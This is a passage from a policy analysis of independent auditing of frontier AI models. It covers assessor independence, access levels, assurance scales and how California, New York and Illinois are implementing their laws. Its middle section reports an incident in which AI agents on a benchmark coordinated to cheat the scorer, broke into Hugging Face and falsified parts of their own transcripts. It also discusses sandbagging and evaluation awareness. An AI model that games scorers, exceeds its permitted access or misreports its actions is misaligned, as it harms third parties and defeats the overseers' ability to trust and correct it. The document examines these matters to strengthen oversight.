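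Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors who are paid more but face no back-checks could still accept side payments from plants.

### The assessors available in 2026

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a few organizations have examined frontier models closely, and their ties to developers vary. METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment. Apollo Research, started with the help of philanthropic grants, specializes in testing whether models deceive people. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to reduce deception. Such joint research is useful, but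 AB 1405 would bar Apollo from conducting a covered audit of a safety process it had materially helped to design.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out how frontier AI audits should be done. AVERI develops methods and standards but does not sell audits, so it may do more to help existing auditors than to increase the number of auditors. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded and do not need developers' business.

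An assessor that takes no money from developers is still not fully independent, because it needs their permission to test unreleased models. A company can punish a critical nonprofit by not inviting it back. How much this matters depends on the assessor's other work. An author from the research nonprofit Redwood Research wrote, in a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. Losing them would be a greater threat to an organization whose main work is testing models before release.

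Money is a more direct problem for small organizations that charge for assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Developers also hire outsiders to add expertise or capacity to their own testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers. These contractors may do excellent work, but they are more like temporary staff than auditors because their work is not meant to check the developer's claims.

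Large accounting firms have the opposite strengths. They have many clients, so losing one AI developer would not ruin them, and they have professional codes and experience in checking records. In EY's *AI assessments*, Helen Brand of the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants argues that AI assessments need people with the right skills and ethical foundation, though her profession would gain from the work. EY has long audited the accounts of Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It is unclear whether fees from those audits would count as a financial interest that Illinois forbids.

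Other firms audit different kinds of AI. BABL AI, for example, audits automated hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, its term for such checking in general, as fragmented and mostly ad hoc. Business groups opposing AB 1405 went further in a letter, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." That is an exaggeration if auditing includes model evaluation, which METR and others already do. It is a fairer description of compliance audits for frontier developers, because no American state requires them until 2028.

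### Which Gujarat reforms would suit frontier AI

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries. In their longer account, Duflo and colleagues suggest that their reforms matter less for large auditors with reputations to protect, though they had no data on such auditors. Frontier AI assessors are better known than Gujarat's small audit firms, and some publish their findings under their own names. But reputation is an imperfect safeguard. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

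Gujarat's auditors cut corners partly because plants would not pay the full cost of an audit, whereas frontier developers can easily afford a proper one. But a Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year and might survive losing one, while a specialist in frontier AI may have only two or three possible clients. The specialist could therefore be more tempted to please them, even if the fees are generous.

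Central payment should transfer best, because it works with any number of auditors. The state could charge each large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself, much as the Gujarat researchers recommended charging plants. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposed something similar for evaluators. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the framework called for government or pooled funding that would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. But central payment will not help much if the developer still chooses the assessor, because the assessor would want to be chosen again.

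Random assignment is harder with so few candidates. If three organizations are qualified to audit a developer, but one helped design its safety tests and another recently hired several of its staff, only one may be left, which would make a random draw pointless. The state could instead choose the auditor, as the European Commission can choose experts for its own evaluations, or at least require developers to change auditors every few years. Rotation would work better with more auditors. Newer proposals for federally licensed IVOs and state-assigned evaluators would also give developers less choice.

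Back-checks would have to change more. An engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney a week later, but a developer may have altered its model by then, and two experts may reasonably disagree about whether a safety test was good enough. Factual findings are easier to recheck. If someone has kept the evidence, a second auditor could confirm that a test took place before release, that the reported score matches the records and that the right executive signed the approval.

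The 20 percent rate would not suit a small market either. If Illinois received five audits a year, officials would recheck only one, and an auditor with a single client would be rechecked once every five years on average. It would be better for officials to recheck a few findings from every audit. This would cost more per audit than in Gujarat, where back-checks added about $180 per plant a year, but there would be far fewer audits to check.

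Honest reports also have to lead to consequences. In a second experiment by the Gujarat researchers, the pollution board inspected some plants more than twice as often. The board issued more citations and warnings but not significantly more of the costly penalties, and in the preliminary results the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

The three state frontier AI laws and California's two new laws don't provide for central payment of auditors, assignment of auditors by someone other than the developer, or back-checks. However, AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt further standards for auditors' independence. For auditors who aren't licensed accountants, the agency could use that power to restore the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a client, or to require rotation. Paying auditors from a central fund would probably require a new law.

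## What an outside assessor can establish about a frontier model

Paying auditors from a central fund would give them less reason to report too favorably on a developer, but even an honest assessor can report only on what it can examine. That depends largely on the terms it and the developer agree on before the work starts.

### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to release a new model only if its safeguards stop people from using it for serious cyberattacks, and invites an outside team to check. The two sides first agree on which version of the model the team will examine, which risks it will cover, and what it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI's Miles Brundage, reports that developers usually write a separate contract for each assessment and rarely make the terms public. Readers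 therefore often can't tell whether the assessors left out a subject by choice or because the developer excluded it.

The developer then gives the team access, usually through an API. The team runs its own hacking tasks, preferably ones the developer has not seen, and has specialists try to get past the safeguards, a practice called *red-teaming*. It also has to bring out the model's best performance (*elicitation*), for example by rewording the instructions, giving the model extra software tools or allowing it many attempts. The team can test the model with the safeguards off to measure what it can do, and with them on to see what a criminal could get from the product.

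These tests don't establish whether the company kept its promise. To check that, the team compares the framework with release checklists and records of executives' decisions. It also reruns some of the developer's own tests to see whether the scores match. Interviews can show how far everyday practice departs from the written procedure. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and says auditors "need access to people, primarily." Illinois gives its auditors an express right to materials but not to interviews.

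The developer normally reads the draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting it correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, but this limit is hard to enforce because a company can soften a finding by asking for a change of emphasis. They also recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

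Few assessments went this far when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they concentrated on what models could do or tended to do. They paid much less attention to how companies make decisions about risk. The Frontier Model Forum also gives outsiders a fairly narrow role, supporting developers' own assessments of capabilities and safeguards.

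### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators have *black-box* access when they can only send a model requests and read its replies, and *white-box* access when they can inspect its weights and other internals. *Gray-box* access gives them a partial view of the internals. More access supports stronger claims:

- With only the released product, a tester can prove that a safeguard fails by getting past it.
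- With special API access, which may include unreleased versions and the ability to switch off safeguards, an assessor can report that a model failed a set of dangerous tasks even with nothing holding it back. The assessor still has to trust the company that this is the version it will release.
- With gray-box access, samples of test logs and company records, an assessor can confirm that the company ran the tests it reported and followed its release procedure in the cases examined.
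- With white-box access to every model, full records of computing use and the authority to question anyone, an assessor can support claims about the whole company, such as that it has no large secret training runs.

An outside assessor needs much less access to show that a model is unsafe than to show that it is safe. One successful attack through the public product disproves a claim that the safeguards always work. But to show that a model *cannot* help with a cyberattack, an assessor would have to rule out every better way of prompting it. Even access to the weights would not be enough, because they are billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

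### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state how much confidence it supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
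| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of API testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
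| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company is obeying agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

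The main difference between levels 1 and 2 is that a level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while a level 2 auditor draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered itself. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

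They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 impossible at the time of writing, but thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. SB 315 sets no level of assurance for the Illinois audit. An auditor checking whether a company followed its release procedure would need something like level 2 to do more than repeat the company's account.

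The proposal would also require auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer may have a well-guarded public product and also an internal research model with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. It may secure its API but leave the weights exposed on a training server, where a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards. The company may also make the same model riskier after the audit by changing a filter or connecting a new tool.

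The scale is useful partly because it shows what each level misses. But the detection lists are the authors' expectations, based on practice in other industries, and the authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. Several of them also work for organizations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from demand for deeper ones.

### METR and the Hugging Face incident

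In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many could not complete their tasks in the permitted way and began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face over several days.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' behavior. The report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it or worked together, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI added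 the last question and set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, from which nearly all the data came.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw *chains of thought*, the text a model generates as it reasons through a problem. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. Without that model, they could not rerun the episode with different instructions to see what changed.

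Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, search the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied. That cost alone falls within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire level 1 audit, so their figures may be too low for incidents involving large numbers of agents. METR took no payment for the work.

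The investigators also tested whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant board activity, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it because pieces were missing. This is a good way to detect gaps in what a company hands over. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

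About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. After the attack began, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active quickly took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their cheats.

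Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler cases. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Still, these findings give auditors a reason to be careful about treating a model's activity log as neutral evidence.

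**What they could not determine.** The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably ask first:

- how the behavior arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how far they had compromised the systems they entered
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate

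OpenAI's own investigation answered part of the question about training. It found evidence that the company had accidentally rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their normal tools failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it. The public therefore still relies mainly on OpenAI's account of what caused the behavior.

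The investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the agents was a more technical weakness, because the same model powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues write that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and might have misled them without their noticing, though they saw no sign that it lied. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model or an open-weight one. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have kept the transcripts confidential and reduced the risk of a model covering for copies of itself.

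One of those readers argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators back. The objection about redaction is only partly right. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but it agreed in advance that the investigators could describe their scope and terms. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. One such note marks missing details about how the main model was trained and used, so readers know that those details are missing but not what they are. The objection about future invitations is harder to answer.

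The investigation is difficult to place on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Its access to logs and staff resembles level 2, but it was shorter than a typical level 1 audit and had no access to the main model. It provides good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much less evidence of why OpenAI's training and controls allowed it. Before the report appeared, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, as The Decoder reported.

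### Why a test result can mislead

A test can miss something a model is able to do. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents on the message board together reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time could have run every test properly and still underestimated the risk. This single case doesn't show how often tests miss capabilities. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to look for sandbagging from level 2 upward, with some access to the model's internals.

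Evaluation awareness can also distort results. Anthropic saw signs that it shaped behavior in 43 percent of the transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce tested a related problem by giving models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the average effects were small, but that answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer do, so evaluators have lost one way to detect this recognition.

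Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but about different uses. Samples from ordinary use can show whether a model behaves as its tests predicted, but an evaluator needs to know whether it would help with a biological attack before anyone tries to use it for one.

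Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. That timescale is their judgment rather than a measured rate, but gaps between assessment and release are easy to find. METR, for example, dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the release. At level 2, an auditor would check that the tested and released models match by comparing statistical patterns in their outputs. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions on which it depends and to lapse when those conditions change. Without this, a yearly audit report would look as valid in its eleventh month as in its first.

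Short testing periods make all of this worse, as the Hugging Face investigation illustrates. OpenAI first planned for two days on site. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample would tend to omit agents that used the message board but never attacked anything. The investigators received the much larger collection for the third visit, and they say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. Even the full six days were less than a third of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice.

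### The missing standards

Two competent teams could test the same model with different tools and numbers of attempts and reach opposite conclusions. No agreed standard for a rigorous audit exists to settle which was right, as Krywko notes. Even if a standard made everyone use the same test, that test could still be a poor one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure.

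The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Better wording would close those gaps fairly easily. His other main objection is that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. A disclosure form is unlikely to fix that while developers decide who gets access.

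The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluation organizations and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. This would help even before anyone agrees on methods. If one team reported that a model could carry out an attack and another reported that it could not, readers could check whether the teams had different tools, time or access. With a single evaluator, readers might take its answer as settled.

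### Whether assessors look at the right risks

Better tests would not help much if assessors examined the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026 alongside eight conditions for effective assessment. The group argues that these conditions are needed because a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. As an example, it cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

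The Hugging Face investigation shows how a competent assessment can overlook an important source of risk. The investigators answered the questions in their agreement, but the agreement left out training, where OpenAI found part of the cause. More time or better software would not have solved this. Assessors need some power to follow the evidence beyond the original scope. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors that power at level 3 by letting them examine any system or decision.

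The concern about neglected harms also applies to the state laws. Brundage and colleagues checked whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover four kinds of risk that they think auditors should assess. They found that both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems, and omit harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. Legislators' choice to concentrate on catastrophic risk in these laws is defensible, but a parent could not learn from a favorable assessment under them whether a chatbot was safe for a teenager.

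An assessment can also protect a company by sounding stronger than it is. A company could quote "We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" after three weeks of API testing or a year with full access, although the finding would mean little in the first case and much more in the second. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to disclose their methods and the nature of their access, and Brundage and colleagues would also have them state the level of assurance. The three state laws require none of this in a transparency report, so a developer can publish the finding without disclosing that it rests on three weeks of API testing.

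## How the laws are being put into effect

The agencies that run the state laws now have to settle much of what those laws leave vague. They must decide which incident reports need a quick response, how much detail to expect in a framework and, in California, which assessors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

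| State | Agency | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| California | Government Operations Agency | Sets the criteria for IVOs and will run the registry of AI auditors |
| California | Department of Technology | Advises the Legislature on which companies SB 53 should cover |
| California | Attorney general | Enforces SB 53 and reports each year on whistleblowers' complaints |
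| New York | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services | Registers large developers, receives reports, makes rules and enforces some duties |
| New York | Attorney general | Enforces other duties |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Receives incident reports, internal-use summaries and redacted audit reports |
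| Illinois | Attorney general | Receives incident reports and redacted audit reports |

### California's Office of Emergency Services

The cybersecurity arm of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for SB 53, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers and members of the public can use the portal to report critical safety incidents, and large developers can use it to submit their summaries of risk from internal use. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to approve them.

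From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on incidents for the Legislature (Mayer Brown, 2025). In the meantime, Cal OES or the attorney general may send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another appropriate state agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This lets Cal OES involve people with more expertise in subjects such as biological weapons.

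LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence a developer must keep. METR and Redwood Research needed about 1,300 transcripts to work out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a state official started asking questions two months after a short incident report, the developer might already have deleted such records.

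So far the definition of a critical safety incident has been the bigger obstacle. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. It also notes that the public learned of this year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had hacked, rather than through mandatory reports to states.

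Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead. Those don't have to include reporting to California, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, so Cal OES could stop hearing about incidents at companies based in California unless federal officials passed the reports on. This was hypothetical in September 2026, when the governor's office said that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

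### What the September executive order did

On 18 September 2026, nine days after he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, Governor Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that got past security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order set three deadlines:

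- By 16 November 2026, the Government Operations Agency had to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs. SB 813 allows until 1 January 2028.
- By 1 December 2027, it must open the registry of AI auditors, set the fees and provide a way to report misconduct. AB 1405 allows until 1 January 2029.

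The order binds only the Government Operations Agency, which had to consult Cal OES and national experts on the recommendations. Newsom named four experts on 23 September, less than eight weeks before the recommendations were due, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They were:

- Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets that SB 813 partly follows
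- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute
- Jason Goldman, who has led product work at Google and Twitter and was the White House's first chief digital officer

The order asked about the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes. The first would require large developers to let IVOs carry out periodic audits and evaluations on site. The second would require independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The third would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing. The fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of events in which developers lose control of a model, including the recent ones.

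The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), which announced the order, describes the second idea as a proposal for outsiders to "write safety plans" for AI companies. The order has no such proposal, and the announcement five days later referred to outsiders verifying safety frameworks. An assessor that wrote a company's plan could not independently check it, which is why AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from auditing their own work.

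### What an order can speed up

Newsom's order only asked for recommendations on the kill switch and the other three changes, and no developer has had to build a kill switch because of it. News coverage made the order sound closer to regulation than it was. For example, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that it revived parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

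A governor can tell a state agency to start work early, move staff to a project and publish guidance ahead of schedule. The agency can also start recognizing IVOs once the criteria for them exist. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a date for the first recognition, but an applicant could plausibly be recognized in the second half of 2027, which would have been unlikely under the original timetable. An IVO's first annual report can come no sooner than 12 months after its recognition, so the Legislature would not receive one before mid-2028.

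The earlier date leaves the agency only four months, because SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the deadline is in May. In that time it must convene its working groups and consider existing standards. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, it must also align its criteria with established auditing standards where practicable. With so little time, the agency will probably borrow heavily from those standards, which are better suited to checking company records than to testing models.

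If California's criteria appear in May 2027, eight months before the audit duty begins in Illinois, they could be useful to Illinois developers and auditors. A developer looking for an auditor could at least see what California expects of a competent and independent assessor. Illinois would not have to accept California's criteria, and a California-recognized IVO would still need to meet the Illinois requirements.

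The order changes AB 1405's deadline for opening the auditor registry to December 2027, but it doesn't change the start date of the ban on unregistered auditors, which is in a separate section. In the text published by CalMatters, the ban still starts on 1 January 2029, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months. Some auditors may sign up early anyway, since registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and clients may find the number reassuring, even though the state does not endorse anyone on the list.

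Funding and rulemaking requirements also limit how fast the agency can act. It can spend registration fees only after the Legislature appropriates them, and it will have none until auditors register. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt regulations, but only through California's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment.

Requiring developers to undergo assessment would take new legislation. SB 813 expressly imposes no such requirement, and Sen. McNerney's office called it a "voluntary flexible framework" when Newsom signed it. A governor cannot add the requirement by order. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place outside assessors inside developers' companies but has not become law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the bill.

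The order's new deadlines are also easier to change than those in the two laws. Nobody can enforce the order in court, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before the May and December deadlines. His successor could withdraw the order or let the deadlines pass unmet. The agency would then have to meet only the deadlines in the two laws.

### New York's new office

New York assigned its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department's new office, DIGIT, receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, and will publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models that includes any changes it recommends to the Act. DIGIT also enforces part of the Act and may approve federal standards as an alternative to the state's incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

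DIGIT can also make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These could matter a good deal for outside assessment, because the Act doesn't specify how much detail a framework must give about a developer's use of third parties. A rule might require developers to state which risks outsiders test, what access they get and how long they have. Requiring an outside audit by rule would be much riskier, because the legislature removed the audit from the bill before passing it, and a developer could argue in court that DIGIT had exceeded its powers.

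Incident reports in New York must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This will help DIGIT distinguish product failures from failures inside a laboratory, which outsiders could rarely have noticed.

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act, is a technology lawyer and the former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His background suits an office that will mostly check whether companies have filed adequate documents, but DIGIT will need other people to judge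 the quality of tests for biological weapons risks.

When Gilman started, Financial Services staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, along with the state's information technology and homeland security agencies, according to radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The state said more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

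Large developers have been able to register since 10 November, when New York's portal opened, and must do so by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Some earlier reports wrongly implied that registration would become compulsory in November. After registering, a developer must file a disclosure statement at least every two years. The statement includes information about the company's owners and names three contacts, so officials should know whom to call about an incident report. The attorney general created her own AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

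Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), the department charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of running the law. The section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the law cost $5 million a year to run and five companies registered, each would pay $1 million under equal shares, while the biggest companies would pay most of the total if shares were based on revenue.

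This arrangement protects DIGIT from the budget problem that could slow California's registry. The money covers the state's costs, and the RAISE Act requires no audit, so the arrangement is not the central fund for auditors that the Gujarat experiment supports. But if legislators wanted the state to choose and pay assessors, New York would already have a way to bill developers for the cost.

Putting the office inside a financial regulator may also help states share confidential AI safety reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they could do so over a platform that financial regulators already use. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to New York but 15 days to report it to California, so sharing reports could alert Cal OES up to 12 days earlier.

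### The research center at Binghamton

On the day registration opened, Hochul also announced a state research center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. The center has $55 million in backing, Chip Dispatch reports. DIGIT will mostly read what developers send it, but the center's researchers will examine AI systems directly. They will study whether the systems are safe and secure, and whether the systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

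The center could become a useful outside evaluator because it would not depend on developers for money, but its access to their models would be limited. The RAISE Act requires developers to register and to provide documents and reports, but it does not require them to give state researchers a model. Unless New York separately creates a right of access, the center will have to work with released products or negotiate for anything more.

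The center's staff could show that a safeguard fails by testing released products, but they would need the developer's permission to test a model before release or with its safeguards off. Even an established government tester can lose that permission. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

A developer that invited the center in would have to disclose this in its New York transparency report. The center might also help DIGIT, for example by advising on whether a framework's tests measure what the developer claims. Such advice would be valuable to a small office and would not require access to any unreleased model.

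### Preparations in Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and groups their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's emergency management agency has the same role as Cal OES but will receive more material, including redacted copies of the annual audits. From 1 January 2027, it needs to be ready to receive incident reports on a 72-hour deadline and developers' internal-use summaries.

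Audit guidance is less urgent but harder to write, because frontier AI has no settled auditing standards. Developers and auditors would benefit from knowing, before they sign a contract, whether the state expects interviews, how many records an auditor should sample and what counts as a material deviation. Non-binding guidance of the kind the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends could answer these questions. It would be most useful by mid-2027, when developers will be choosing their auditors.

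### The timetable from 2026 to 2028

| Date | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York | The final version of the RAISE Act becomes law |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois | The governor signs SB 315 |
| 9 September 2026 | California | The governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 18 September 2026 | California | The governor orders faster work on both laws |
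| 21 September 2026 | New York | The governor announces DIGIT's first full-time employee |
| 10 November 2026 | New York | Registration opens, and the governor announces the research center |
| 16 November 2026 | California | Recommendations for stronger laws are due |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | The RAISE Act takes effect, and large developers must have registered |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | SB 315 takes effect, except for frameworks and audits |
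| 1 January 2027 | California | SB 813 takes effect, and annual reporting on incidents begins |
| 1 May 2027 | California | Criteria for IVOs are due under the executive order |
| 1 December 2027 | California | The auditor registry is due under the executive order |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Criteria for IVOs are due under SB 813 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Framework and audit duties begin |
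| January 2028 | New York | DIGIT's annual reports begin |

### Choices for the officials in charge

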